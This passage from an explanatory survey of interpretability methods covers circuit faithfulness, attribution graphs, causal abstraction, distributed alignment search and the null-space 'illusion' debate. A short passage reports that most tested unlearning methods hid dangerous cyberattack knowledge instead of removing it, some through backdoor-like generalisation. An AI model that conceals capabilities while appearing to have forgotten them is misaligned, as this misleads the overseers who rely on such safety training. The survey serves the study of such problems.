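should be small for every K. It was small when the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst sets, they found differences of up to 3.09, almost as large as the effect they were trying to explain.

Faithfulness was the weakest of these tests. The 26-head circuit's score differed from the full model's by 0.46, while a reduced circuit without the backup and negative name movers came within 0.1. Yet it was much easier to show that the reduced circuit was incomplete, so a high faithfulness score isn't enough to identify the right circuit.

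Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the right name by detecting which one is repeated, then repeating both should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" into the middle of the text, the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4 percent of cases, up from 0.7 percent. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4 percent. They admit that someone could have thought of these examples without the circuit, and their analysis does not cover the S-inhibition heads' attention to the second "Mary". Even so, defenders of circuits want explanations to yield predictions of this kind.

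### How an attribution graph is made

The circuit in GPT-2 small took a lot of manual work and left out the MLP layers. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that tracing features through these layers can produce an intractably large circuit, because a feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A transcoder avoids this by approximating the layer's computation with a small number of active features.

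In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a six-stage method based on transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which show the steps a model takes to produce one token on one prompt. They describe their approach as reverse engineering, which they divide into finding the parts, describing them, working out how they interact and testing the result.

1. **Train a replacement for the MLP layers.** A cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream x at layer ℓ and computes feature activations a, from which it reconstructs the MLP outputs y of that layer and all later ones:

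   a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

   ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{ℓ′ ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{ℓ′→ℓ} a^{ℓ′}

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises having many active features. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each token.

2. **Fit it to one prompt.** The replacement makes mistakes. In an 18-layer test model, it agreed with the original on the most likely next token for only half of a set of prompts that left out the easiest cases. The researchers therefore add an error term wherever the reconstruction differs from the real MLP output. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation at the values they had in the original run.

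3. **Draw the connections.** With these parts frozen, one feature's direct effect on another is linear. The strength of the connection from s to t is

   A_{s→t} = a_s w_{s→t}

   where a_s is the activation of s and w_{s→t} is the total weight of the direct paths between them. The connections into a feature add up to the input it receives. Error terms have outgoing connections but no incoming ones.

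4. **Prune the graph.** The researchers keep the nodes and connections that contribute most to the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by about 20 percent. A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

5. **Group features by hand.** Features that play the same role on the prompt become one "supernode". In a prompt asking for an acronym, for instance, three features responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, and all that mattered was that it begins with D.

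6. **Test the graph on the original model.** The researchers suppress or activate a supernode in the original model and compare the effects with those that the graph predicts.

After step 2, the adjusted replacement gives exactly the same output as the original because the error terms make up for whatever it misses. The matching output is no evidence that the two work in the same way, so that evidence has to come from step 6. Ameisen and colleagues compare the adjusted replacement to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere.

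### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, first identifying Texas and then its capital, or it could have memorised the answer from a similar sentence. Lindsey and colleagues' graph suggests that it does some of both. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, "capital" features activate features that make the model say a capital, and both paths activate features for saying "Austin". The "Dallas" features also connect directly to the "Austin" features.

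The researchers tested the graph by setting groups of features to a negative multiple of their normal activation. Suppressing "Dallas" also weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" much the same. Without the "say a capital" features, the model completed the sentence with words that were not capitals.

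They then looked for the features that represent California when the prompt mentions Oakland instead of Dallas. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original prompt and activated the California features, the model answered "Sacramento". Replacements that were not US states sometimes had to be activated more strongly, possibly because they fit less naturally into this circuit.

A top-down experiment could also have produced the Sacramento result, since the intervention amounts to giving a variable called "state" the value it has on another input. The graph further shows where that variable gets its value, what else the answer depends on, and that there is a second route to the answer.

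Lindsey and colleagues chose the groups and labels before measuring the effects, which makes the tests more convincing. But their method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, and this guarantees some of the agreement with the graph, so they give most weight to changes in the model's output.

### Groups and labels are already high-level

The "Texas" supernode is a set of several features that people chose to group together, and these features belong to a second network, not to Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. One of them responds to law and government in Texas, but the diagram omits this detail because it does not matter for this prompt. In another graph, the group for Michael Jordan includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name.

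Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate grouping features, but no method covered all the cases they needed. They group features by whatever aspect is "important for the claim we are making about the mechanism". The published diagrams are therefore high-level causal descriptions, with variables such as the state and the type of answer, and researchers must use their judgement to derive them from the features. The researchers at least choose these variables after seeing what is active in the model, so the variables are less likely to be simply their own assumptions.

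The labels can still be wrong. For addition, the researchers could check each feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and they found many mistakes in labels they had based on ordinary text. For example, they had mislabelled a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 as a feature for sums ending in 5. Labels for vaguer concepts, such as different kinds of refusal, are probably less accurate, and there is no full list of cases to check them against.

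Some roles don't correspond to any single feature. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. The "feature" for saying "during" is only a group of features that people put together, and its members change from prompt to prompt.

### Where attribution graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, and even these examples capture only a small fraction of what happens in the model.

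Circuits traced with transcoders leave part of the model's computation unexplained. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest transcoder's reconstruction error was 21.7 percent on a normalised scale. For some inputs, the error terms hide almost all of the computation. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malware in scrambled capital letters, it refused, but they could not trace where the refusal came from because almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms. This is worrying because safety researchers often want to know how a model handles such unusual inputs.

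Frozen attention is a more basic limit. The graph shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model moved it. When the model continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the attention head attended to that token because the word before it was "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph left out how the model picked 1945.

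A graph with frozen attention would probably miss most of the algorithm for indirect object identification. It would show "Mary" being copied, but not how the S-inhibition heads change where the name movers attend. *Circuit Tracing* also kept attention fixed in its perturbation tests, so those tests could not reveal effects that go through changes in attention.

Inactive features can matter too. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar people or facts suppress them. To explain why the model invents an answer, a researcher has to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but the graphs include only active features unless the researcher already suspects which others to add.

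Finally, the replacement may compute things differently from the original. Ameisen and colleagues ablated individual features and measured the effects on other features, which had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence that the graph predicted. When they made the same perturbations in both networks, the effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. This may be partly because a cross-layer transcoder's features can write to many layers at once. For an analogy about Copenhagen, single-layer transcoders gave a path of seven steps, all made of Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder reduced the path to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it misrepresents the mechanism if the original model builds up the signal step by step.

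### Neurons as the parts of a mechanism

Craver holds that a mechanism consists of parts of the system itself. Transcoder features belong to a separate network that researchers trained to imitate the system, so it is debatable whether they count as parts of a mechanism. Cammarata objects to this approach, arguing that researchers should study the original network directly and that its neurons are readable enough.

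In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Cammarata acknowledges that the figures depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as a single job. On this view, many apparent mixtures come from neurons extending their role during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

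Tigges and colleagues tested neurons more systematically in another Qwen model. They zeroed the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in its expert layers, where the model uses only some groups of MLP neurons for each token, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. AI agents then wrote a short description of what each neuron does. A judge model using these descriptions could distinguish passages that make a neuron fire from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Predicting the activation at every token is harder. Predictions based on the descriptions undid 73 percent of the damage from removing a neuron that could be undone. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

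Ameisen and colleagues found in 2025 that neurons did worse than transcoder features on all their measures, even after they zeroed the weak activations. The 2026 studies pay more attention to what a neuron contributes than to which texts activate it, but they do not show that the earlier comparison was wrong. Shone and Dunlap interpret neurons with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which uses the average effect of small changes in activations to read out the concepts a model represents at a given layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noise from some token positions corrupts this average, and offer an improved version of the lens.

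Using the lens, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. So a mechanism for recalling one fact may have many parts, each readable. The number of parts could become a problem, since inneratom-ai found that larger models need more neurons per token.

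Arora and colleagues traced circuits for questions like the Dallas example directly in MLP neurons, without a replacement network. They found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by steering them. The two-step description therefore doesn't seem to be an artefact of transcoders. But the researchers still had to group neurons into steps and name the steps, and a circuit of MLP neurons does not by itself explain what determines which tokens attention heads attend to.

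In their work on safety applications, Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to examine "unlearning", training meant to make models forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested seem to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it, even though a model's answers can make it appear to have forgotten. The methods that generalised did so through something resembling a backdoor.

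## Causal abstraction as a formal link between algorithm and network

Circuit researchers eventually group components into high-level variables, such as the state that contains Dallas, while top-down researchers start with such variables and look for them in the activations. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) argue that both make the same kind of claim, proposing a simple algorithm as a simplification of the network. The simplification is faithful if matching interventions on the algorithm and the network have matching effects. Atticus Geiger has developed this view since 2020 with Thomas Icard, Christopher Potts and others.

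An understandable algorithm that gives the same answers as a network is often easy to write, but the network may compute those answers quite differently. Some explanation methods don't check for this difference. LIME, for example, fits a simple model to a network's outputs for inputs close to a given one, so it gives the same explanation for any two networks that behave alike. Distinguishing such networks requires intervening on their internal states.

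### Causal models and alignment maps

A causal model consists of a set of variables, the values each can take, and a mechanism for each variable, which is a function that computes its value from other variables. An algorithm for adding three numbers a, b and c is a small example. Apart from the inputs, it has two variables:

S = a + b

y = S + c

A neural network is also a causal model. Its variables are activations, and its weights determine the mechanisms. Intervening on a variable means replacing its mechanism with a constant. For instance, if we set S to 9, the algorithm outputs 9 + c whatever a and b are.

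To compare the algorithm with the network, a researcher needs an alignment map. For each variable X of the algorithm, the map specifies a set Π_X of activations and a function π_X that translates their values into a value of X. Activations that correspond to no variable go into a leftover set. Together, the functions π_X give a translation τ from states of the network to states of the algorithm, and a translation ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm.

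Let L be the network, H the algorithm, L_i the network under intervention i, and Run the state that a model ends up in. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under this map if

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. One can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or one can translate the intervention and run the algorithm. Both routes have to lead to the same state. Choosing an input counts as an intervention too, so the condition also covers ordinary behaviour.

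An abstraction can ignore variables, merge several variables into one, or merge several values of a variable. For example, a network can find the larger of two positive numbers x₁ and x₂ with three neurons,

ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The output is half the sum of the three. Now drop the third neuron and let its contribution come straight from the inputs, merge the other two into one variable, and record only which of them is positive. The result is a familiar algorithm: check which number is larger and output that one.

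Geiger and colleagues connect merging values with Yablo's pigeon, which responds to scarlet and crimson in the same way. If a merged value hides a difference that affects the algorithm's other variables, the condition above fails. Causal abstraction therefore gives a precise test for part of what Woodward means by the right grain.

### From voters to neurons

The formal work began outside interpretability. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) asked what it would mean for a model of a person's beliefs and desires to be a faithful abstraction of a model of neurons. They started from a definition that Rubenstein and colleagues proposed in 2017 and showed that it was too permissive.

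In one of their counterexamples, X₂ copies X₁ in the first model, while the two variables are independent in the second. Suppose the only allowed interventions are setting X₁ in the first model and setting both variables to the same value in the second. The models behave alike under these interventions, so each counts as an abstraction of the other, even though X₁ causes X₂ only in the first.

Beckers and Halpern therefore derive the translation of interventions from the translation of states. In constructive abstraction, the version they expected to be most useful, each high-level variable also has its own separate cluster of low-level variables. One of their examples involves 99 voters in three groups of 33, whose votes depend on which advertisements a campaign runs. The high-level model contains only the vote total for each group. Setting all the votes in a group amounts to setting its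 total, but it is unclear what high-level change would correspond to changing one person's vote. Intervening on one neuron in a group raises the same question.

Separate clusters suit neural networks badly, because one neuron can contribute to several variables. Beckers and Halpern discuss a similar case from physics, in which an object's mass affects both its kinetic and its potential energy, so it belongs to neither alone. *Causal Abstraction* addresses this by allowing a change of coordinates before the clustering, which must be reversible so that no information is lost. The new coordinates can be directions that run across many neurons, and a rotation is the simplest way to obtain them.

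Most trained networks are also unlikely to match an algorithm exactly. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) proposed a graded version, which takes the largest mismatch over all low-level interventions. Geiger and colleagues let the researcher choose how to measure a mismatch, how to weight each intervention, and whether to report an average or the worst case. The worst case seems more relevant to safety, but experiments usually report an average.

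### Interchange interventions

The translation is obvious for inputs and outputs, but for an intermediate variable such as S, nobody knows beforehand which pattern of activations represents 9. An interchange intervention avoids this problem by taking the pattern from another run. It combines an activation patch in the network with a parallel swap in the algorithm. The researcher runs the algorithm and the network on a "base" input, but sets the variable, and the activations at its supposed location, to the values they had on a "source" input. The researcher then checks whether the two outputs agree.

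The recorded activations count as the network's version of the variable's recorded value because the same input produced both. If two inputs produce the same activations at a location but different values of the variable, that location can't represent the variable.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the outputs agree:

IIA = E_(b,s) [ 1{ τ(y_L(b, s)) = y_H(b, s) } ]

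Here b is the base input and s the source input. The network's output after the swap is y_L, the algorithm's is y_H, and the expression in square brackets is 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't.

The score depends on which pairs of inputs the researcher uses. If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and the score is the share of ordinary inputs on which the network and the algorithm agree. If S has the same value on both inputs, even a location with no effect on the output will pass. Scores therefore mean little without a comparison, such as the score of an arbitrary location or a rival algorithm.

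### A worked example

Suppose a network adds three numbers using two hidden neurons:

h₁ = 0.6S − 0.8c

h₂ = 0.8S + 0.6c

y = −0.2h₁ + 1.4h₂

where S is again a + b. Both neurons mix S with c, but the output is always correct:

y = (−0.12 + 1.12)S + (0.16 + 0.84)c = S + c

The base input (1, 2, 3) gives S = 3 and c = 3, so h = (−0.6, 4.2) and y = 6. The source input (4, 5, 1) gives S = 9 and c = 1, so h = (4.6, 7.8) and y = 10. If the algorithm keeps c from the base but takes S from the source, it outputs 9 + 3 = 12. The question is whether some swap inside the network also gives 12.

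Consider the direction u = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The dot product of h with u is

0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ = (0.36 + 0.64)S + (−0.48 + 0.48)c = S

and the same calculation with the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6) gives c. In these rotated coordinates, the base activation is (3, 3) and the source activation is (9, 1). Swapping only the S coordinate gives (9, 3). Rotating back to the neurons gives

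h = 9 × (0.6, 0.8) + 3 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (3, 9)

y = −0.2 × 3 + 1.4 × 9 = 12

Other swaps with the same two inputs do not give 12:

| What comes from the source run | h | y |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−0.6, 4.2) | 6 |
| Neuron 1 | (4.6, 4.2) | 4.96 |
| Neuron 2 | (−0.6, 7.8) | 11.04 |
| Both neurons | (4.6, 7.8) | 10 |
| Position along (−0.2, 1.4), the output weights | (−1, 7) | 10 |
| Position along u = (0.6, 0.8) | (3, 9) | 12 |

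A researcher who tested only single neurons would wrongly conclude that the network has no variable for a + b. Neuron 2 comes close, but swapping it also transfers part of the source's c. The direction of the output weights fails too. Moving the activation along that direction gives full control over y, but the swap gives 10 because the direction mixes S and c in equal parts. A direction can therefore control the output well without representing the variable being tested.

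The successful swap has the same form as steering, h + αv. It adds 6u to the base activation h, so v is u and the strength α is 6. This strength is the difference between the two values of S, 9 − 3, and the algorithm predicts the exact output that should follow. In most steering experiments, the researcher chooses the strength and predicts only roughly how the behaviour will change.

### Distributed alignment search

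The equations in the example show the right direction, but in a trained network researchers have to search for it. Earlier studies tried one group of neurons after another. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search, a faster and more general method that learns a rotation by gradient descent.

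Let h_b and h_s be the activations on the base and source inputs, and R the matrix that rotates them. The swap replaces h_b with

h′ = R⁻¹(P₀Rh_b + P₁Rh_s)

where P₁ keeps the rotated coordinates assigned to the variable and P₀ keeps all the others. The search looks for the R that minimises

Loss(R) = Σ_(b,s) CE(y_L(b, s), y_H(b, s))

where the network computes y_L from h′. The cross-entropy CE is small when the network gives a high probability to the output that the algorithm predicts.

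Training changes only R, leaving the network's weights and the algorithm fixed. The researcher chooses by hand which layer to search and how many dimensions each variable gets. In the two-neuron network, the search would only have to find one angle.

Geiger and colleagues tested the method on the hierarchical equality task, which psychologists use to study relational reasoning in children and animals. The input consists of four objects w, x, y and z, and the answer is

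(w = x) = (y = z)

The task takes two pairs of objects, and the answer is true if both pairs match or neither does. It is therefore true for AABB and ABCD but false for ABCC. The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. A small three-layer network, trained on the task with a random vector for each object, solved it perfectly, even for vectors that were not in the training data.

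They then looked for the variables of the obvious algorithm and of two alternatives that also solve the task. One alternative has a single intermediate variable for whether w = x. The other stores only which object w is and makes all comparisons in the last step. The table gives interchange intervention accuracies in the first layer, in percent. The learned rotations are from a network with 16 neurons per layer and use eight dimensions for each variable.

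| Intermediate variables | Learned rotation | Best neurons from exhaustive search | Neurons closest to the rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = x and y = z | 100 | 60 | 73 |
| w = x only | 90 | 64 | 60 |
| Identity of w | 52 | 50 | 46 |

Since the answer is either true or false, guessing would score about 50 percent. The obvious algorithm therefore matches the network perfectly after a rotation but poorly without one. With only one dimension per variable, the score was still 88 percent, and with two it was 97 percent. In the second layer, the score for both comparisons was at most 57 percent, presumably because the network has already begun to combine the two results. The scores are slightly inflated because they are the best of three runs and come from the data on which the researchers trained the rotation.

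The 90 percent for w = x alone is compatible with the 100 percent above it. A network can implement both algorithms, because leaving the variable for y = z out of the obvious one gives the alternative with only the variable for w = x.

A perfect score also doesn't show how the network encodes the variable. The dimensions for w = x might store w and x separately, and later layers might compare them. To test this, the researchers learned a second rotation within those dimensions and looked for the identity of w. This scored only 51 percent, so the network does seem to represent whether w and x are equal.

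The same check gave a different result for a BERT model that the researchers had trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. The two sentences differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". They found a location that appeared to represent whether one word implies the other, again with 100 percent accuracy. But they could split it into separate representations of the two words with 97 to 98 percent accuracy, which suggests that it was closer to a record of both words than a representation of the relation between them.

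As a control, Geiger and colleagues ran the search on networks with random weights. In small ones, no rotation scored above chance. Accuracy rose in networks with far more hidden neurons than inputs, because a larger random network offers more structure to exploit. They read the result as evidence that the method can't create behaviour that the network lacks. But because wide random networks can score above chance, a score somewhat above chance in a very wide layer is weak evidence that a network implements the algorithm.

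### Patching, circuits, sparse autoencoders and steering

*Causal Abstraction* describes most other interpretability methods as tests of very small algorithms. Activation patching, for instance, tests a chain from the input through one component to the output. If patching the component reproduces the whole effect of changing the input, the component carries all of that effect, so the algorithm needs no direct link from input to output.

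A test of a circuit's faithfulness corresponds to an algorithm with an input, an output and a switch. Turning the switch on represents cutting every connection outside the circuit, after which the behaviour should survive. Because this algorithm leaves out the steps inside the circuit, Wang and colleagues' measurement of 87 percent faithfulness for indirect object identification tests only whether the behaviour survives the cuts. The claims that some heads detect the repeated name and others copy the remaining one needed separate experiments.

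A sparse autoencoder provides new coordinates, as a rotation does, but the change is exact only if the autoencoder reconstructs the activations perfectly, which never happens in practice. Researchers then also have to work out which features correspond to which variable. Lindsey and colleagues did something similar when they grouped their transcoder features into supernodes.

Steering fits the framework if the translation ω covers steering interventions instead of interchange interventions. The algorithm then contains a control that the researcher can adjust, with a predicted effect on the output. Geiger and colleagues accept this as a form of causal abstraction, but a less informative one. If an interchange intervention succeeds at some place in the network, researchers can also control the network there, but the converse doesn't hold. Steering can push activations to values that no input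 ever produces. In the extreme case, a component has the same value on every input, so swapping that value between inputs has no effect, but adding a vector to it may change the output a great deal. Geiger and colleagues write that experiments of this kind "will fail to uncover how the network reasons", though they may show how to control its reasoning.

This settles part of the dispute about the honesty vector of Zou and colleagues. Adding the vector shows that it can control the model's behavior. To show that honesty is a variable in the model's own computation, a researcher would have to record the activation's position along the honesty direction on one prompt, insert it while the model processes another, and compare the answer with the prediction of an algorithm in which honesty is a variable. The researcher could run this test without knowing the circuit but would need the algorithm,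 and there is no obvious one for honesty.

### What it takes to implement an algorithm

Philosophers have long asked what it takes for a physical system to carry out a particular computation. An early answer was that the system's states must map onto the states of the computation. Hilary Putnam and John Searle objected that, with a free choice of mapping, almost anything would implement almost any computation. David Chalmers replied that the system must also have separate parts, and the causal relations between them must mirror the structure of the computation.

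Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) make this idea precise in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. On their account, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network after the network is translated into new coordinates. The translation must belong to a permitted class, such as rotations. They defend this account using an interventionist view of explanation like Woodward's. An algorithm that passes the test correctly predicts what would happen under every intervention it describes, and it shows how to bring those results about. The interventions are also modular, so changing one variable leaves the others as they were.

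The account also bears on when an internal state represents something. By Harding's earlier criteria, a state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses this information, and the state can be wrong. Take the variable for y = z, and suppose a network treats one pair of different objects as a match and gives the wrong answer. We would naturally say that the network misrepresents this pair, but a slightly different algorithm that counts the pair as a match would fit the network perfectly, and by that standard the network makes no mistake. Calling this an error therefore requires preferring the simpler algorithm even though it fits less well.

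Whether a network counts as implementing an algorithm depends partly on which translations between them are allowed. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that computes the answer to the equality task from all four objects in a single step. It also checks whether the first pair matches, but doesn't use the result. Together, the answer and this unused result determine whether the second pair matches. A reversible translation can therefore supply the missing variable, and the circuit counts as implementing the step-by-step algorithm. However, setting the result of the first comparison requires replacing several of the circuit's mechanisms at once. Sutter and colleagues prove that if any translation is allowed, a network that meets mild conditions implements every algorithm for its task.

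Geiger, Harding and Icard accept these results and keep the permissive definition of implementation, but they ask for more from a good explanation. Besides explaining behavior on inputs they have already tested, researchers usually want to know what the system will do with new inputs or after further training. Suppose a child solves the equality task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. If the child compares the items in each pair and then compares the results, the child should also manage with arrows in place of faces, provided they can tell up from down. An algorithm encoded in a form that the system itself works with gives a reason to expect success on new inputs, whereas a contrived translation does not. Geiger, Harding and Icard think this may partly justify the usual restriction to linear maps, but expect that different systems and tasks will need different restrictions.

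The defence is reasonable, but it makes "the network implements this algorithm" a weak claim by itself. To judge such a claim, a reader needs to know which translations the researchers allowed and whether the match also held on inputs not used in the search.

### Which weights compute the variable

A successful search restricted to rotations shows that a variable has a location in the network and that changing the value there has the effects the algorithm predicts. It doesn't show which weights compute the variable or which use it.

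Suppose we replace everything before the two neurons in the adding network with a lookup table that lists the correct h₁ and h₂ for every input. No part of the table adds a to b, but every swap along u gives the same result as before, because the result depends only on the activations that the inputs produce and on what the rest of the network computes from them. Replacing the rest of the network with different weights that compute the same function would also leave the accuracy unchanged. A search may also find a direction that the network does not ordinarily use.

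Researchers can narrow the gap by repeating the search in every layer. If they find a variable in one layer but not in the layer before, the network probably computes it between the two. This shows roughly where to look for the mechanism, but a layer of a language model contains many attention heads and thousands of neurons.

Lorenz and Tull (2026) define a stronger relation in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*. Ordinary causal abstraction matches interventions. Their mechanism-level version also assigns each mechanism m of the algorithm to a particular arrangement π(m) of the network's components, and requires that

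m(τ(x)) = τ(π(m)(x))

for any values x that enter those components. For the variable S, this means that translating the inputs and adding them must give the same result as running the assigned components and translating what comes out. A lookup table could still pass, but the researcher would at least have to say which components do the adding, and circuit researchers try to find out exactly that. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often typical examples of causal abstraction meet the stronger condition.

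## Does a successful intervention show that the model uses the variable?

Swapping activity along a direction changes the output only if the base and source activations differ along that direction and later layers respond to changes along it. A direction that the model uses to carry a variable meets both conditions. But a direction that the model never uses may also meet them, if it combines a part of the activation that differs between base and source with an unrelated part that later layers respond to. Interchange intervention accuracy doesn't distinguish these cases. Since 2023, researchers have argued about how often such unused directions produce successful interventions and whether it matters.

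### A direction made of two unrelated parts

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrated the problem with a tiny network that takes a number x and returns it unchanged. It has three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0h₁ + 2h₂ + 1h₃ = x

The third unit carries x to the output. The first also holds x, but its output weight is 0, so it is disconnected. The second would affect the output, but it is 0 on every input, so it is dormant.

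Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Swapping the third unit changes h from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5) and the output from 1 to 5, as it should. Now swap along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the other two units. The source lies 4/√2 further along this direction than the base, so the swap adds (2, 2, 0) and gives

h = (3, 2, 1)

y = 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5

The output is again 5, although the third unit still holds 1. The difference between the inputs came from the disconnected unit, and the effect on the output came from the dormant one. Swapping either unit alone would not have changed the output.

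Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. The S-inhibition heads signal which name position to avoid, and the name mover heads read this signal. The layer 8 MLP lies between these two groups of heads and seemed to contribute little, but when they ran distributed alignment search on its neurons, they found a direction that appeared to represent the position. Patching along this direction between sentences that mention the names in opposite orders reduced the logit difference by 46.7 percent on names and sentence templates that the search had not seen.

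They then split the direction into the part in the null space of the MLP's output matrix, where changes add nothing to the residual stream, and the rest. The null space has at least 2,304 dimensions, because the MLP has 3,072 neurons but the residual stream has only 768 dimensions. Without the null-space part, the direction lowered the logit difference by only 13.5 percent. Patching the MLP's whole activation raised it by 8 percent, so the layer's natural response to the other sentence did not push the model towards the other name. The search even found a direction with a stronger effect after the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, which contain no learned information about names.

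They found the same pattern with facts in GPT-2 XL. A patch along one direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when they removed the direction's null-space part. This may explain why methods that edit facts by changing a layer's weights also work in layers where the model does not seem to store the fact.

### Is using the null space a mistake?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the null-space test to the third unit of the tiny network, which Makelov and colleagues regard as the true carrier of x. That unit's direction also lies partly in the null space of the output weights. Without that part, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20 percent of the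 effect remains, so the test rejects the correct unit.

Earlier layers determine the directions in which activations vary across inputs, while later layers determine which changes affect the output. The directions of variation need not avoid the later layers' null space, so Wu and colleagues expect faithful directions to lie partly in a null space quite often.

Makelov and colleagues partly anticipated this. They acknowledge that their labels for the tiny network are artificial, because rotating its hidden layer gives the "illusory" direction the role of the third unit. They think a real transformer is different, since the same rotation would have to mix an MLP's neurons with the residual stream that bypasses it. This reply treats the boundaries between components as part of the explanation. A circuit researcher will readily accept that, but someone interested only in what the activations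 represent has less reason to.

Wu and colleagues also questioned the evidence, because the MLP patch changed which name the model preferred in only 4.2 percent of cases. They would count that as a failure to find the variable. Their own search in the residual stream of the same layer reached about 70 percent. A large fall in the logit difference can also reflect a very small change in probability. If the model gives one of two names a probability of 0.505, lowering this to 0.5025 halves the logit difference without changing the answer. In the experiment on facts, the researchers trained and tested the search on the same single pair of facts, so it could succeed with a direction that just returns the source's answer.

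Makelov and colleagues argue that 46.7 percent is a lot for one component, because several components usually contribute to the same signal. But a researcher who reported interchange intervention accuracy, as is usual, would not have claimed to find the variable in that MLP.

Wu and colleagues seem right that the null-space test can't settle the question by itself, but the whole-activation patch is harder to dismiss. Swapping the tiny network's entire hidden layer also changes the output to 5, so the combined direction in that network passes a test that the MLP direction fails.

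### Activations that no input produces

No input to the tiny network could produce the patched activation (3, 2, 1), because the second unit is otherwise always 0. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that interventions commonly produce such activations. Suppose the natural activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the second coordinate of its topmost point gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. With enough swaps, this happens for any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes. Grant and colleagues also measured divergence from natural activations in language models for difference-in-means vectors, sparse autoencoder reconstructions and distributed alignment search.

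Divergence can be harmless because later layers may not be affected by it, either because it lies in their null space or because they depend only on whether a value is positive. It is "pernicious" when it activates a hidden pathway, a unit or direction that is inactive on natural inputs but affects behaviour once the intervention activates it.

In their example, a network has three ReLU units and assigns an input to class A if the units' sum is above zero. Each class has two natural inputs. One class A input activates the first unit, the other activates the second, and the class B inputs activate none. The researchers add the difference between the class means to each class B input, as in ordinary steering. The network then assigns both to class A. For one, the first unit reaches 0.25, as it does for a natural class A input. For the other, only the third unit is active, and no natural input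 activates it. The same vector therefore produces the expected answer through the natural pathway on one input and through a hidden pathway on the other.

A divergent activation can also change the network's behavior in contexts that weren't tested. In an extended version of the example, the network has a third class, C, which it normally outputs only when a context value exceeds 1. After the intervention, a value of 0.75 is enough. Someone who tested the vector only in contexts with lower values would not notice the change.

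Grant and colleagues stress that whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim being made. A hidden pathway does not count against the claim that an honesty vector can control a model's answers, but it is a serious objection to the claim that the model normally uses that direction.

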